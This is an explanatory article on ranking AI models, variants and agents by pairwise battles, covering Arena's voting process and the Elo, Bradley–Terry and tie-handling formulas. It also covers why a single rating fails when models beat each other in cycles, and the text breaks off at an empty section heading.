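# Elo-style pairwise ranking of AI models, variants and agents, and its agreement with human preferences

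## How models are compared in pairs

Pairwise ranking evaluates AI systems by giving two of them the same task and having a judge decide which did better. Each comparison is called a battle. Evaluators run many battles with different pairs and convert the results into a rating for each system, much as chess federations rate players. The judge may be a member of the public, an expert, another AI model or the rules of a game. The best-known pairwise ranking comes from Arena, a public website where visitors vote on the answers of chat models. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. AI companies also run battles in private to choose among versions of a system they are still building.

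Whether the resulting table shows what users prefer, as people tend to assume, depends on who judged, what tasks the judges saw, and how their verdicts were converted into scores.

### Why evaluators ask which answer is better

Many tests of language models have an answer key. A multiple-choice question has one right option, and code either passes its test cases or fails them. Most requests to chatbots, such as for a wedding speech or advice on a quarrel with a neighbour, have no correct answer that anyone could write down in advance. The Berkeley-based research group LMSYS argued in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post with the first results from the week-old site, that a program can hardly grade such open-ended answers, and that evaluators usually have to rely on people to compare answers in pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues on the site's methods, adds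 that a fixed list of questions can leak into the training data of later models, which makes high scores less reliable.

Marks from 1 to 10 are hard to compare across people because people use the scale differently. Suppose a strict reader gives two answers 5 and 6, and a generous reader gives the same answers 8 and 9. Both readers prefer the second answer. But if the strict reader saw only the second answer and the generous reader saw only the first, the worse answer would get 8 and the better one 6. Evaluators can reduce this problem by training a small team of raters on a shared rubric. Chiang and colleagues had tens of thousands of untrained volunteers, for whom a consistent rubric was hard to set, so they asked only for a comparison.

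A pairwise comparison does not measure how good either answer is. It is recorded as one win and one loss whether both answers are superb or both are useless. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every predicted chance of winning the same. In the first table that LMSYS published, for the week from 24 April to 1 May 2023, Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had trained itself, ranked first of nine open models with a rating of 1169. That rating could not show whether Vicuna's answers were any good, or how it compared with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, which were not yet in the table.

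A plain vote also discards how strongly the voter felt, because slight and strong preferences both count as one win. Some protocols keep part of that information. In NVIDIA's arena tool, annotators choose among five options from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", and can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the match. NVIDIA advises developers to use another method instead of the arena when they have a ground truth and a metric that measures it, since a metric doesn't need human annotators.

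### One battle on Arena

On Arena, voters write their own prompts. A visitor might ask for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site sends the request to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can ask both models follow-up questions before voting. In the version of the site that Chiang and colleagues describe, the voter can choose the first model, the second model, "tie", or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes the same sequence, after which the site draws new models for the next request.

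The fourth button is the only one that lets voters judge the answers in absolute terms, to say that neither was good enough. A rating based only on wins, losses and ties does not capture that judgment.

The models' names stay hidden until the user votes because a famous name could sway the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the models were anonymous when the user cast it. Users can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count towards the leaderboard. An answer may still name the model or its maker, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI".

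Because voters write the tasks, the questions are new, varied and close to what people actually ask. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. But the mix depends on who uses the site. In the conversations behind the roughly 240,000 votes gathered by January 2024, 77% were in English and the average length was 1.3 turns, so most voters judged a single exchange. The team expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts typed into a chat page may not resemble those in specialised or commercial use.

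### From battles to a win matrix

Evaluators collect the results in a win matrix, a table of how often each system beats each of the others. In an invented example with three models and no ties, A wins three of its five battles against B, B wins six of its seven against C, and A and C never meet.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 of 5 | no battles | 3 of 5 (60%) |
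| **B** | 2 of 5 | – | 6 of 7 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| **C** | no battles | 1 of 7 | – | 1 of 7 (14%) |

B has the highest overall win rate, even though A won most of the battles between them. B leads because seven of its twelve battles were against C, which it nearly always beat, while A faced only B. If A had instead faced C seven times and won six of those battles, and B had not faced C at all, A would have won 9 of 12 battles, or 75%. B would have won 2 of 5, or 40%, with the same record against A as before.

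B has the higher raw win rate because it faced an easy opponent, and it would still come first after a million battles in the same proportions. Five battles are also too few to establish that A is better than B.

Real schedules are just as uneven. In its first week LMSYS favoured pairings it expected to be strong, then switched to drawing pairs evenly, and added one of the nine models only towards the end. By 2024, Chiang and colleagues were deliberately concentrating votes on pairs of similar strength, where the winner is harder to establish. In their simulation, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win matrix to a set precision, while a rule that picked the most informative pairs needed 4,400.

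There are too many models to compare every pair equally often in practice. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, so an equal spread would give each pair about a hundred votes, and a model that Arena has retired can never be compared directly with one added later. Evaluators therefore need a method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents and can rank two models that have never been compared directly. Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry scores do both by giving each model a single number, which evaluators can use to estimate the chance of winning in any pairing.

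### What competes, and who judges

A row of the win matrix may represent a model at one particular setting, as entries on Arena's text leaderboard often do. In November 2026, the leader was Gemini 4 Carbon at "High", and Claude Fable 5.2 was listed at "Max". These settings usually determine how much reasoning the model does before it answers. A result at one setting does not automatically carry over to another, so a user who runs the model at a cheaper setting may get weaker answers than its rank suggests.

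A variant is one version of a system, such as a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) or the same model with a different prompt. Some variants compete publicly under codenames before their release. Arena said in August 2025 that Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had been tested on the site as "Nano Banana".

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools, for instance by searching the web or editing files. It needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory, so a battle between agents compares combinations of model and harness. When Arena tested 21 such combinations on coding work in September 2026, the choice of harness changed the cost significantly, even among combinations with similar success rates. The same model may also appear on several leaderboards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*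 records that Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its "Max" setting, joined a leaderboard for web development on 23 October 2026 and one for agents the next day. Each leaderboard has its own competitors and tasks, so ratings from different leaderboards cannot be compared.

The judges differ even more than the competitors, and only some of them express a human preference. Members of the public choose by whatever matters to them, which may be accuracy, tone or the length of the answer, and they rarely explain their choice. Experts express a better informed human preference. To check the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge a sample of battles without knowing the models' names. The students checked factual claims with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Readers this careful will mark down a fluent answer for a false date that a casual visitor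 may miss.

Evaluators use language models as judges because they are fast and cheap, and hope that their verdicts match people's, although a model has no stake in the answer. LMSYS had GPT-4 grade Vicuna before it opened the arena to human voters. But Arena found in 2026 that language models choose their own answers more often than human judges choose them.

In games such as chess, the rules determine the winner, whether or not people liked the play. A rating from thousands of chess games between two agents can therefore measure their chess skill well but have no bearing on which agent people would rather work with.

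Rankings use the same formulas for all these judges, and the resulting tables look alike. A reader who wants to know what people prefer first needs to check who or what decided the battles. If it was a model or a rulebook, the ranking's agreement with human preferences still has to be tested against human votes.

### Where the method comes from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used paired comparison to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the strength of an attitude. He assumed that the impression an item makes varies slightly from one occasion to the next around a typical value. On this assumption, the more consistently people judge one item above another, the further apart the two typical values must be. This let him place items on a scale without anyone giving them numerical scores.

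In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied how to rank chess players after a tournament in which some pairs had not met, the same problem posed by the empty cells in the table above. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed an equivalent model in 1952. It is now called the Bradley-Terry model, and Zermelo's version went uncredited for a long time. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, developed a practical rating system for chess. It adjusts a player's rating after each result by an amount the player can calculate by hand. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970.

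Machine translation researchers used human comparisons to evaluate language systems well before chatbots. From the late 2000s, the organisers of WMT, an annual evaluation campaign, asked annotators to rank several systems' translations of the same sentence, then split each ranking into pairs. They later switched from these relative rankings to scoring each translation separately on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used Elo ratings to compare checkpoints of an assistant in training, and LMSYS mentioned this work when it chose Elo for Chatbot Arena a year later.

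The first Chatbot Arena leaderboard was based on about 4,700 votes. Chiang and colleagues later replaced its Elo ratings with Bradley–Terry scores, which they considered better for statistical estimation. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations as of June 2026, with over 10 million visitors a month.

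## How Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry scores are computed

Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same curve to convert the difference between two models' scores into a probability of winning, but they compute the scores differently. An Elo system updates the two models' ratings after each battle and does not use that battle again. A Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores that make all the recorded results together most probable.

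### The Elo formula

Suppose model A has the rating R_A and model B has the rating R_B. Before they meet, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, so if there are no ties, E is A's chance of winning. B's expected score is 1 − E. When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and E is one half. The number 400 sets the scale of the ratings, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

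| A's lead in points | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Small leads matter very little in practice. A model that is 10 points ahead of another wins about 514 of every 1,000 battles between them, and someone who used both for a week would probably not notice the difference.

After the battle, A's rating changes to

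R_A′ = R_A + K(S − E)

Here S is the score A actually got and R_A′ is its new rating. The evaluator picks the constant K, called the K-factor, which caps how far one battle can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 32, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat, because its expected score was already 0.64.

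### Ten battles in two orders

Suppose A and B both start at 1000, with K = 32, and each wins five of ten battles. The table tracks A's rating when its five wins come first.

| Battle | Result for A | A's expected score | Change | A's new rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | 0.50 | +16.0 | 1016.0 |
| 2 | win | 0.55 | +14.5 | 1030.5 |
| 3 | win | 0.59 | +13.2 | 1043.7 |
| 4 | win | 0.62 | +12.1 | 1055.8 |
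| 5 | win | 0.66 | +11.0 | 1066.8 |
| 6 | loss | 0.68 | −21.9 | 1045.0 |
| 7 | loss | 0.63 | −20.1 | 1024.9 |
| 8 | loss | 0.57 | −18.3 | 1006.6 |
| 9 | loss | 0.52 | −16.6 | 990.0 |
| 10 | loss | 0.47 | −15.1 | 974.9 |

If A wins the first five battles and B wins the next five, A finishes at 975 and B at 1025. If B wins the first five and A the next five, the final ratings are swapped. Each model has five wins in both cases, but the one that won the later battles ends up 50 points ahead, with a predicted 57% chance of winning the next one. In the first case, each of A's wins added fewer points than the one before, and by the time A began to lose, its rating was high enough that each loss took away a lot of points.

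If the two models take turns winning, starting with A, the ratings end much closer, at 995 and 1005. A smaller K also reduces the effect of match order. With K = 4, the value in LMSYS's early ranking code, five wins followed by five losses leave a gap of about one point.

This dependence on order makes sense for chess players. A player who loses five games and then wins five may well have improved, so the latest games are a better guide to the next one. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its battles on a voting site, so its early battles are as informative as its later ones.

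In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 battles in which model A had a fixed 51%, 55% or 60% chance of beating model B. To test how much order matters, they fed the same results through the Elo formula in different orders, starting both models at 1400 each time. At 60%, one order was enough to separate the models. Nearer to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, so the ranking depended on where the sequence stopped. Ratings averaged over 100 or more orders were stable, and at 55% they consistently put A ahead.

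They repeated the test with K set to 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Chess usually uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With a single match order, a larger K made the ranking of close models less reliable. When they averaged over 100 orders, a larger K helped because the ratings moved apart sooner.

A very small K also produced a wrong ranking. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A and C never met. With K = 1, even the average over 100 orders put C above B, at 1361 to 1343. B had lost points to A, and the battles between B and C moved points too slowly to bring C's rating below B's. With K = 16, the averages were in the correct order, at 1341 for B and 1333 for C.

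Boubdir and colleagues used human data from an earlier project with 400 prompts and older open models from the Flan and Dolly families, leaving out ties. The larger of two Flan models won 64% of its battles against the smaller and was rated higher at every K and in every battle order they tried. Dolly-v2-7b won only 51% of its battles against Dolly-v2-12b. For that pair, ratings from a single order were volatile, but averages over 100 orders were stable if K was fairly small.

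They advise averaging ratings over at least 100 orderings of the battles, using a small K for close competitors and a larger one where the gap is obvious, and not assuming that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C. Reshuffling removes the effect of order, but every shuffle reuses the same votes, so the average can be stable even when there are too few battles. In 400 battles, for example, a split of 51% to 49% is 204 wins to 196, and the models would be tied if four of the leader's wins had gone the other way.

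### Fitting all the battles at once

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength p and assumes that

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A's odds of beating B are then p_A to p_B. If A is one and a half times as strong as B, it should win three battles for every two that B wins. Writing each strength as a power of e, p = e^θ, turns the formula into a logistic curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

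The number θ (theta) is the model's Bradley–Terry score. Writing each strength as a power of ten instead, p = 10^(R/400), gives exactly the Elo expectation. Elo and Bradley–Terry therefore assume the same relationship between strength and the probability of winning.

That assumption means odds multiply along a chain. In the invented example in the previous section, A won three of five battles against B, B won six of seven against C, and A never met C. The odds are 3 to 2 for A over B and 6 to 1 for B over C, so the model's odds for A over C are 9 to 1, a 90% chance of winning. On the Elo scale, A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 311. A now ranks first because the fit accounts for B's easier schedule. The 90% is an extrapolation, and it is wrong if C is good at exactly what A is bad at.

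Now let A and C meet ten times, with A winning eight. The chain predicted 90% and the new battles show 80%, so no set of three scores can match all the results exactly. The fit has to choose the scores that come closest, and it measures closeness by the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the results that actually occurred. Here the likelihood is

L = P(A beats B)^3 × P(B beats A)^2 × P(B beats C)^6 × P(C beats B)^1 × P(A beats C)^8 × P(C beats A)^2

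Each probability appears once for every time that result occurred. Computers maximise the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum and has its peak at the same scores. At the peak, the slope of log L is zero in every direction. The slope with respect to θ_A is

(A's wins) − (the number of wins the scores predict for A)

The best scores are therefore those under which every model's predicted number of wins equals its real number.

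| Pair | Result | Observed rate | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 of 5 | 60% | 53.6% |
| B against C | 6 of 7 | 86% | 81.1% |
| A against C | 8 of 10 | 80% | 83.2% |

A's predicted wins are 5 × 0.536 + 10 × 0.832, or 11.0, which matches its 11 actual wins, three against B and eight against C. Predicted wins also match actual wins for B, with eight, and C, with three. A now leads B by 25 points and C by 278. Its lead over B fell from 70 points to 25, although they played no new battles, because A did worse against C than B's record had suggested.

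L does not depend on the order of the battles, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives A and B equal scores in the ten-battle example above, no matter whose wins came first.

The fit cannot give a finite score to a model that has won every battle, because raising its score always makes the results more probable. The same problem occurs if one group of models has won every battle against all the others. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) includes an optional penalty on large scores to prevent overfitting and ensure that the fit has a unique solution. The penalty pulls scores towards zero and has the most effect on models with few battles.

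### Elo as a stepwise approximation

The Elo update follows from the same likelihood. For a single battle between A and B, the log-likelihood is

S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E)

which is ln E if A wins and ln(1 − E) if A loses. Its slope with respect to R_A works out as

(ln 10 / 400) × (S − E)

Moving R_A in the direction of S − E makes the observed result more probable. If the step size K absorbs the constant ln 10/400, the change in R_A is K(S − E), which is the Elo update. Elo therefore takes one step per battle to increase the log-likelihood of that battle's result, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit adds up the slopes of the log-likelihood from all battles and adjusts the scores until the total is zero.

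Elo ratings also never settle. Even if both ratings are exactly right, the next update moves them away, because A's result is 0 or 1 while E lies in between. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this both the benefit and the drawback of updating step by step, since the ratings can follow changes in the competitors or voters but do not converge to a fixed true value if there is one. A larger K makes the ratings follow changes faster but also fluctuate more.

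The choice of update can affect how well ratings predict battles. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replayed Arena battles in chronological order and used four rating systems to predict each result from the battles before it. Elo was less accurate than the other three by a median of 3.6 percentage points. The others were Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which also track how uncertain each rating is, and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each battle. This version's formula differs from Elo's only in its units, its step size and the weight it gives to ties, so tuning probably explains much of the gap between those two.

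### The scale and the anchor

Fitting software usually works with natural logarithms, in which a difference of 1 in θ means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying such scores by 400/ln 10, which is about 173.7, and adding a constant converts them to the Elo scale. In their post, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe multiplying the scores by 400 and adding 1000, which gives Elo points only if the software fitted the scores in base 10. With natural logarithms, as in the post's own formulas, a 400-point lead would mean odds of about 2.7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The choice does not change the order of the models or the predictions, and the post rightly calls it cosmetic, but a reader who applies the chess formula to the published numbers needs to know which scale they are on.

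The added constant is arbitrary because the likelihood depends only on differences between scores. Evaluators must choose it, either by giving one model, the anchor, a fixed score or by fixing the average score of all models. In the three-model example, setting the average to 1000 gives A a score of 1101, B 1076 and C 823. Anchoring C at 1000 instead gives A 1278 and B 1253.

When scores are set to average 1000, adding a model can change all the others' scores. Suppose a fourth model joins, 300 points stronger than A, and the gaps between the other three stay the same. A's score then has to drop from 1101 to 1001, even though A hasn't lost a battle. Arena addressed the same problem in its agent scores, which it bases on behaviour during tasks as well as on votes. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a collection of software announcements, Arena has anchored those scores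 to a set of established models since 18 November 2026, so that a model's score does not fall just because the average of the field rises.

Ratings from tables with different anchors are not comparable. The sample output for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a software package described below, uses votes released in 2025 and ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1124, below Vicuna-13B's 1169 in LMSYS's first table. This does not mean Vicuna was the better model, because its rating reflects a lead over eight other open models of early 2023, while Gemini was rated against a much stronger field.

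The size of a gap between two models depends on the tasks and the judges as well as the models, so two leaderboards would not be comparable even if they shared an anchor. If two models are 400 points apart when voters judge with care, the better one wins 91% of battles. If half the voters clicked at random, it would win about 70%, and the fitted gap would shrink to about 150 points. Easy prompts can have a similar effect, since they give the better model fewer chances to outperform the other. A 50-point lead on a coding leaderboard may therefore reflect a larger or smaller difference in ability than a 50-point lead in general chat.

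### Why Arena changed its method

LMSYS soon found that its Elo ratings varied a lot. It looked for a value of K that would keep them stable while letting new models climb quickly, and eventually averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the battles. This stabilized the ratings, but LMSYS also used these shuffles to calculate the error margins, which came out too wide.

In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry and explained why in an update to *Chatbot Arena*. Elo suits chess, where players' strength changes and many organisers need to update ratings without seeing every past game. LMSYS had the complete record of battles in one place, and most of its models did not change. The two methods gave very similar mean ratings and nearly the same order of models, but Bradley–Terry gave better error margins.

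The assumption that models stay the same was weakest for commercial models, which their makers can change without notice. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When it separated them for the new method, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would beat the June version 57% of the time. LMSYS could not say why. Users might have preferred the March version, but the mix of users and prompts might also have shifted over the summer, and the March version had never been compared with the models added after July. LMSYS put it back on the site, where it kept performing well over about 1,000 new votes. A Bradley–Terry fit ignores when votes were cast, so a change in voters or prompts between two models' periods on the site can affect their scores.

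Arena, then called LMArena, released the current version of its method on 18 December 2025 as Arena-Rank, an open-source Python package. The package uses the Bradley–Terry fit described above, with an extension that adjusts for features of a battle such as the style of the answers. It also weights battles and calculates error margins with a formula instead of repeated resampling. The company reported that the package runs more than 30 times faster than the old code. It can also rank basketball teams or video game players, since the only input it requires is who played whom and who won.

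Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear, so that a pairing with thousands of votes does not dominate one with a few dozen. The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right, and without them an AI model's score depends partly on which opponents the site happened to give it. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the weights would be unnecessary, because any mix of opponents would lead to the same scores in the long run. Weighting also widens the error margins, because the rare pairings with few votes count for more.

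The extension for features adds terms to the difference between the two scores before the curve turns it into a probability. Arena used it in May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new kind of battle. It had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias and estimated its size as part of the fit. The position term then accounts for the advantage of appearing on the left, so that advantage no longer raises models' scores.

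According to Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), anyone can audit the leaderboard with the package and data Arena publishes. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check that the method works as described but cannot fully recompute the live leaderboard.

### Ties

The formulas so far allow only a winner and a loser, but ties are common. They made up roughly 30% to 40% of battles in the three collections that Tang and colleagues studied, so how a leaderboard handles them affects a large part of its data.

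The simplest way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for each side. In Elo, the score S is then one half, and a favourite with a 100-point lead loses 4.5 points for a tie when K is 32. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss in its Bradley–Terry fit. Some programs get the same result with whole numbers by counting a decisive battle as two wins for the winner and a tie as one win for each model. LMSYS's early Elo code also treated "both are bad" votes as ties.

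Evaluators can also drop ties and rank models only on battles with a winner. The new battles that Arena added in May 2026 in effect work this way, because Arena discards those where the user skips the vote and all the rest have a winner.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model,

P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + η p_B)

P(B wins) = p_B / (p_B + η p_A)

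and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant η (eta) is at least 1. It acts as a threshold, as if judges named a winner only when the difference they noticed was large enough. At η = 1 there are no ties, and the original model returns. The Davidson model uses a constant ν (nu) instead:

P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

P(tie) = ν√(p_A p_B) / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

Suppose A wins 40 of 100 battles against B, loses 20 and ties 40.

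| Treatment of the ties | A's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 70 |
| Rao–Kupper | 85 |
| Dropped | 120 |
| Davidson | 120 |

A is ahead under every treatment of ties, but its lead ranges from 70 to 120 points on the same votes. This is another reason not to compare ratings across leaderboards. With only two models, Davidson's method gives the same result as dropping ties, because the ratio of strengths depends only on the ratio of wins to losses. With more models, the two methods can differ because ties also affect how the fit balances one pair against another.

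Counting a tie as half a win pulls the two ratings together. Tang and colleagues argue that a tie often doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a strong model and a weak one will both answer an easy question correctly, such as what the capital of France is. They tested this idea by skipping the rating update after every tie, while still requiring the systems to predict ties. Relative to each system's own baseline, accuracy rose by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On battles between search models, for example, the share of outcomes Elo predicted correctly rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so making fewer updates doesn't explain the improvement.

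They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts as on others and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they tied, except in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where ties were slightly rarer.

That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Davidson formula, in which equal strength makes ties more likely, also predicts a tie rate that hardly changes with the rating gap. If equal models tie 40% of the time, the formula predicts ties in 39% of battles at a gap of 100 points and 36% at a gap of 200. The gain in prediction is more persuasive, but it is small, and it comes from systems that update ratings after each battle. Arena fits all its battles together, and the study did not test whether dropping ties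 would improve that fit.

A single tie constant for the whole leaderboard is too crude if some prompts and pairs of models lead to ties more often than others. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli and colleagues (2024) let the tendency to tie vary by pair. They calculate each pair's value from a few numbers per model, which avoids needing a separate constant for each of thousands of pairs. They report that this significantly improves the fit to the observed results.

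Extra constants increase the risk of overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data that do not carry over to new battles. But a method that predicts ties well can estimate how often two models will do equally well, which helps someone decide whether the cheaper one is good enough.

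## When one number cannot order the competitors

Elo and Bradley–Terry both describe each model by a single strength θ, and assume that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

P(A beats B) = F(θ_A − θ_B)

F is a fixed curve that rises with the difference between the two scores and equals one half when they are equal. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, and Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape. With either curve, A's predicted chance of beating B cannot depend on anything particular to that pair, such as A being good at exactly the tasks where B is weak. When actual results do depend on such things, the scores mispredict some battles, and a model's rank can depend on which other models are in the table.

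### Transitivity when the better model sometimes loses

Even a much better model loses some battles, so statisticians define transitivity in terms of probabilities. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists three versions. Each applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beats C at least half the time. The moderate version requires A's win rate against C to be at least the lower of the first two rates, and the strong version requires it to be at least the higher one.

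Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 70%.

| Assumption | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Thurstone | exactly 78.2% |
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 77.8% |

Weak stochastic transitivity guarantees a ranking in which every model wins at least half its battles against each model below it. Strong stochastic transitivity also guarantees that a higher-ranked model does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Evaluators rely on this stronger property when they compare all models with a single baseline model. Without it, a different baseline could produce a different order.

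Bradley–Terry requires more than either, since it fixes the exact rate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always choose a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the other. Otherwise they decide by comfort, and usually pick the more comfortable car. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, so with one score per car,

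θ_1 − θ_2 > θ_3 − θ_4

Adding θ_2 − θ_3 to both sides gives

θ_1 − θ_3 > θ_2 − θ_4

Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5% of comparisons, while car 2 always beats car 4 because of its fuel economy. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 is correct, but no set of scores gives the right percentages.

People's real choices seem to follow a similar pattern. Shah and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1959 in which single-score models fitted poorly. In one of them, strong stochastic transitivity usually held even though the data rejected every single-score curve tried. A leaderboard can likewise have the right order but the wrong predicted win rates.

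### Rock, paper, scissors

When systems beat each other in a cycle, a single rating cannot even order them correctly. Suppose three systems, Rock, Paper and Scissors, fight 100 battles per pair. Rock wins 90 against Scissors, Scissors wins 90 against Paper, and Paper wins 90 against Rock, so each system has 100 wins and 100 losses. A Bradley–Terry fit matches each system's predicted total wins to its actual total, which here gives all three the same rating. The predicted chance of winning is then 50% for every pair, although the real chance is 90% or 10%. More battles would not help, because the totals would stay balanced.

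*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) states exactly when one number per competitor is enough. Ratings can reproduce every winning chance only if, for any three competitors A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1. Here all three odds are 9 to 1, so the product is 729.

Published results for the Go program Zen and seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo contain a real cycle among Zen, an AlphaGo variant with a value network, and another with a policy network. The value network estimates who is winning, and the policy network proposes moves.

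| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The policy variant got the highest rating of the three competitors because it always beat Zen, although the value variant won most of the games between the two variants.

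### How a copy changes the ranking

If an exact copy of Rock joins the invented example, the two Rocks split their battles 50–50, and every other pair keeps its old results. Paper then has two opponents that it usually beats, and Scissors has two that usually beat it.

| System | Wins before | Rating before | Wins after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 100 of 200 | 1000 | 190 of 300 | 1072 |
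| Rock | 100 of 200 | 1000 | 150 of 300 | 1000 |
| Copy of Rock | – | – | 150 of 300 | 1000 |
| Scissors | 100 of 200 | 1000 | 110 of 300 | 928 |

Adding a copy of Rock moves Paper to the top of the ratings, although no system has changed. The new ratings give Paper a 70% chance of beating Scissors, but Paper actually loses nine out of ten battles against it. As more copies of Rock are added, Paper's lead over Rock approaches 382 points, and its predicted chance of beating Scissors approaches 99%. Adding copies of Scissors instead would have put Rock first.

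Balduzzi and colleagues use a similar example to show that a competitor's Elo rating can rise when copies of an opponent it beats are added to the pool. Copies would not change the ratings if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. When it is wrong, a rating partly measures how well a system does against the kinds of opponent that are common in the pool. Arena's weights do not remove this effect, because each copy adds new pairings, which get their own weights.

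Exact copies are rare on public leaderboards, but near-copies are common because one company may enter several versions or settings of the same model. The problem is greater during development. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about population-based training, in which developers train many versions of an agent at once and use ratings to decide which to keep. A version can earn a high rating by exploiting a weakness that most of the other versions share, even if outside opponents don't have it.

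### Where cycles come from

Cycles can appear even when every judge is consistent, for example when a third of a site's voters ask for code, a third for letters and a third for facts, and each group ranks three models differently.

| Voters who ask for | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C |
| Letters | B | C | A |
| Facts | C | A | B |

A beats B among the coders and the fact seekers, so it wins two thirds of their battles. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces the observation of such cycles to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it, and they are now called Condorcet cycles.

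Cycles can also arise by chance. If three models each battle the other two once, there are eight possible sets of results, two of which are cycles, so a judge who tossed a coin each time would produce a cycle in 25% of trios. A study that reports cycles in 20% of trios may therefore show mainly that the judge could not tell the answers apart.

### Cycles in the verdicts of judging models

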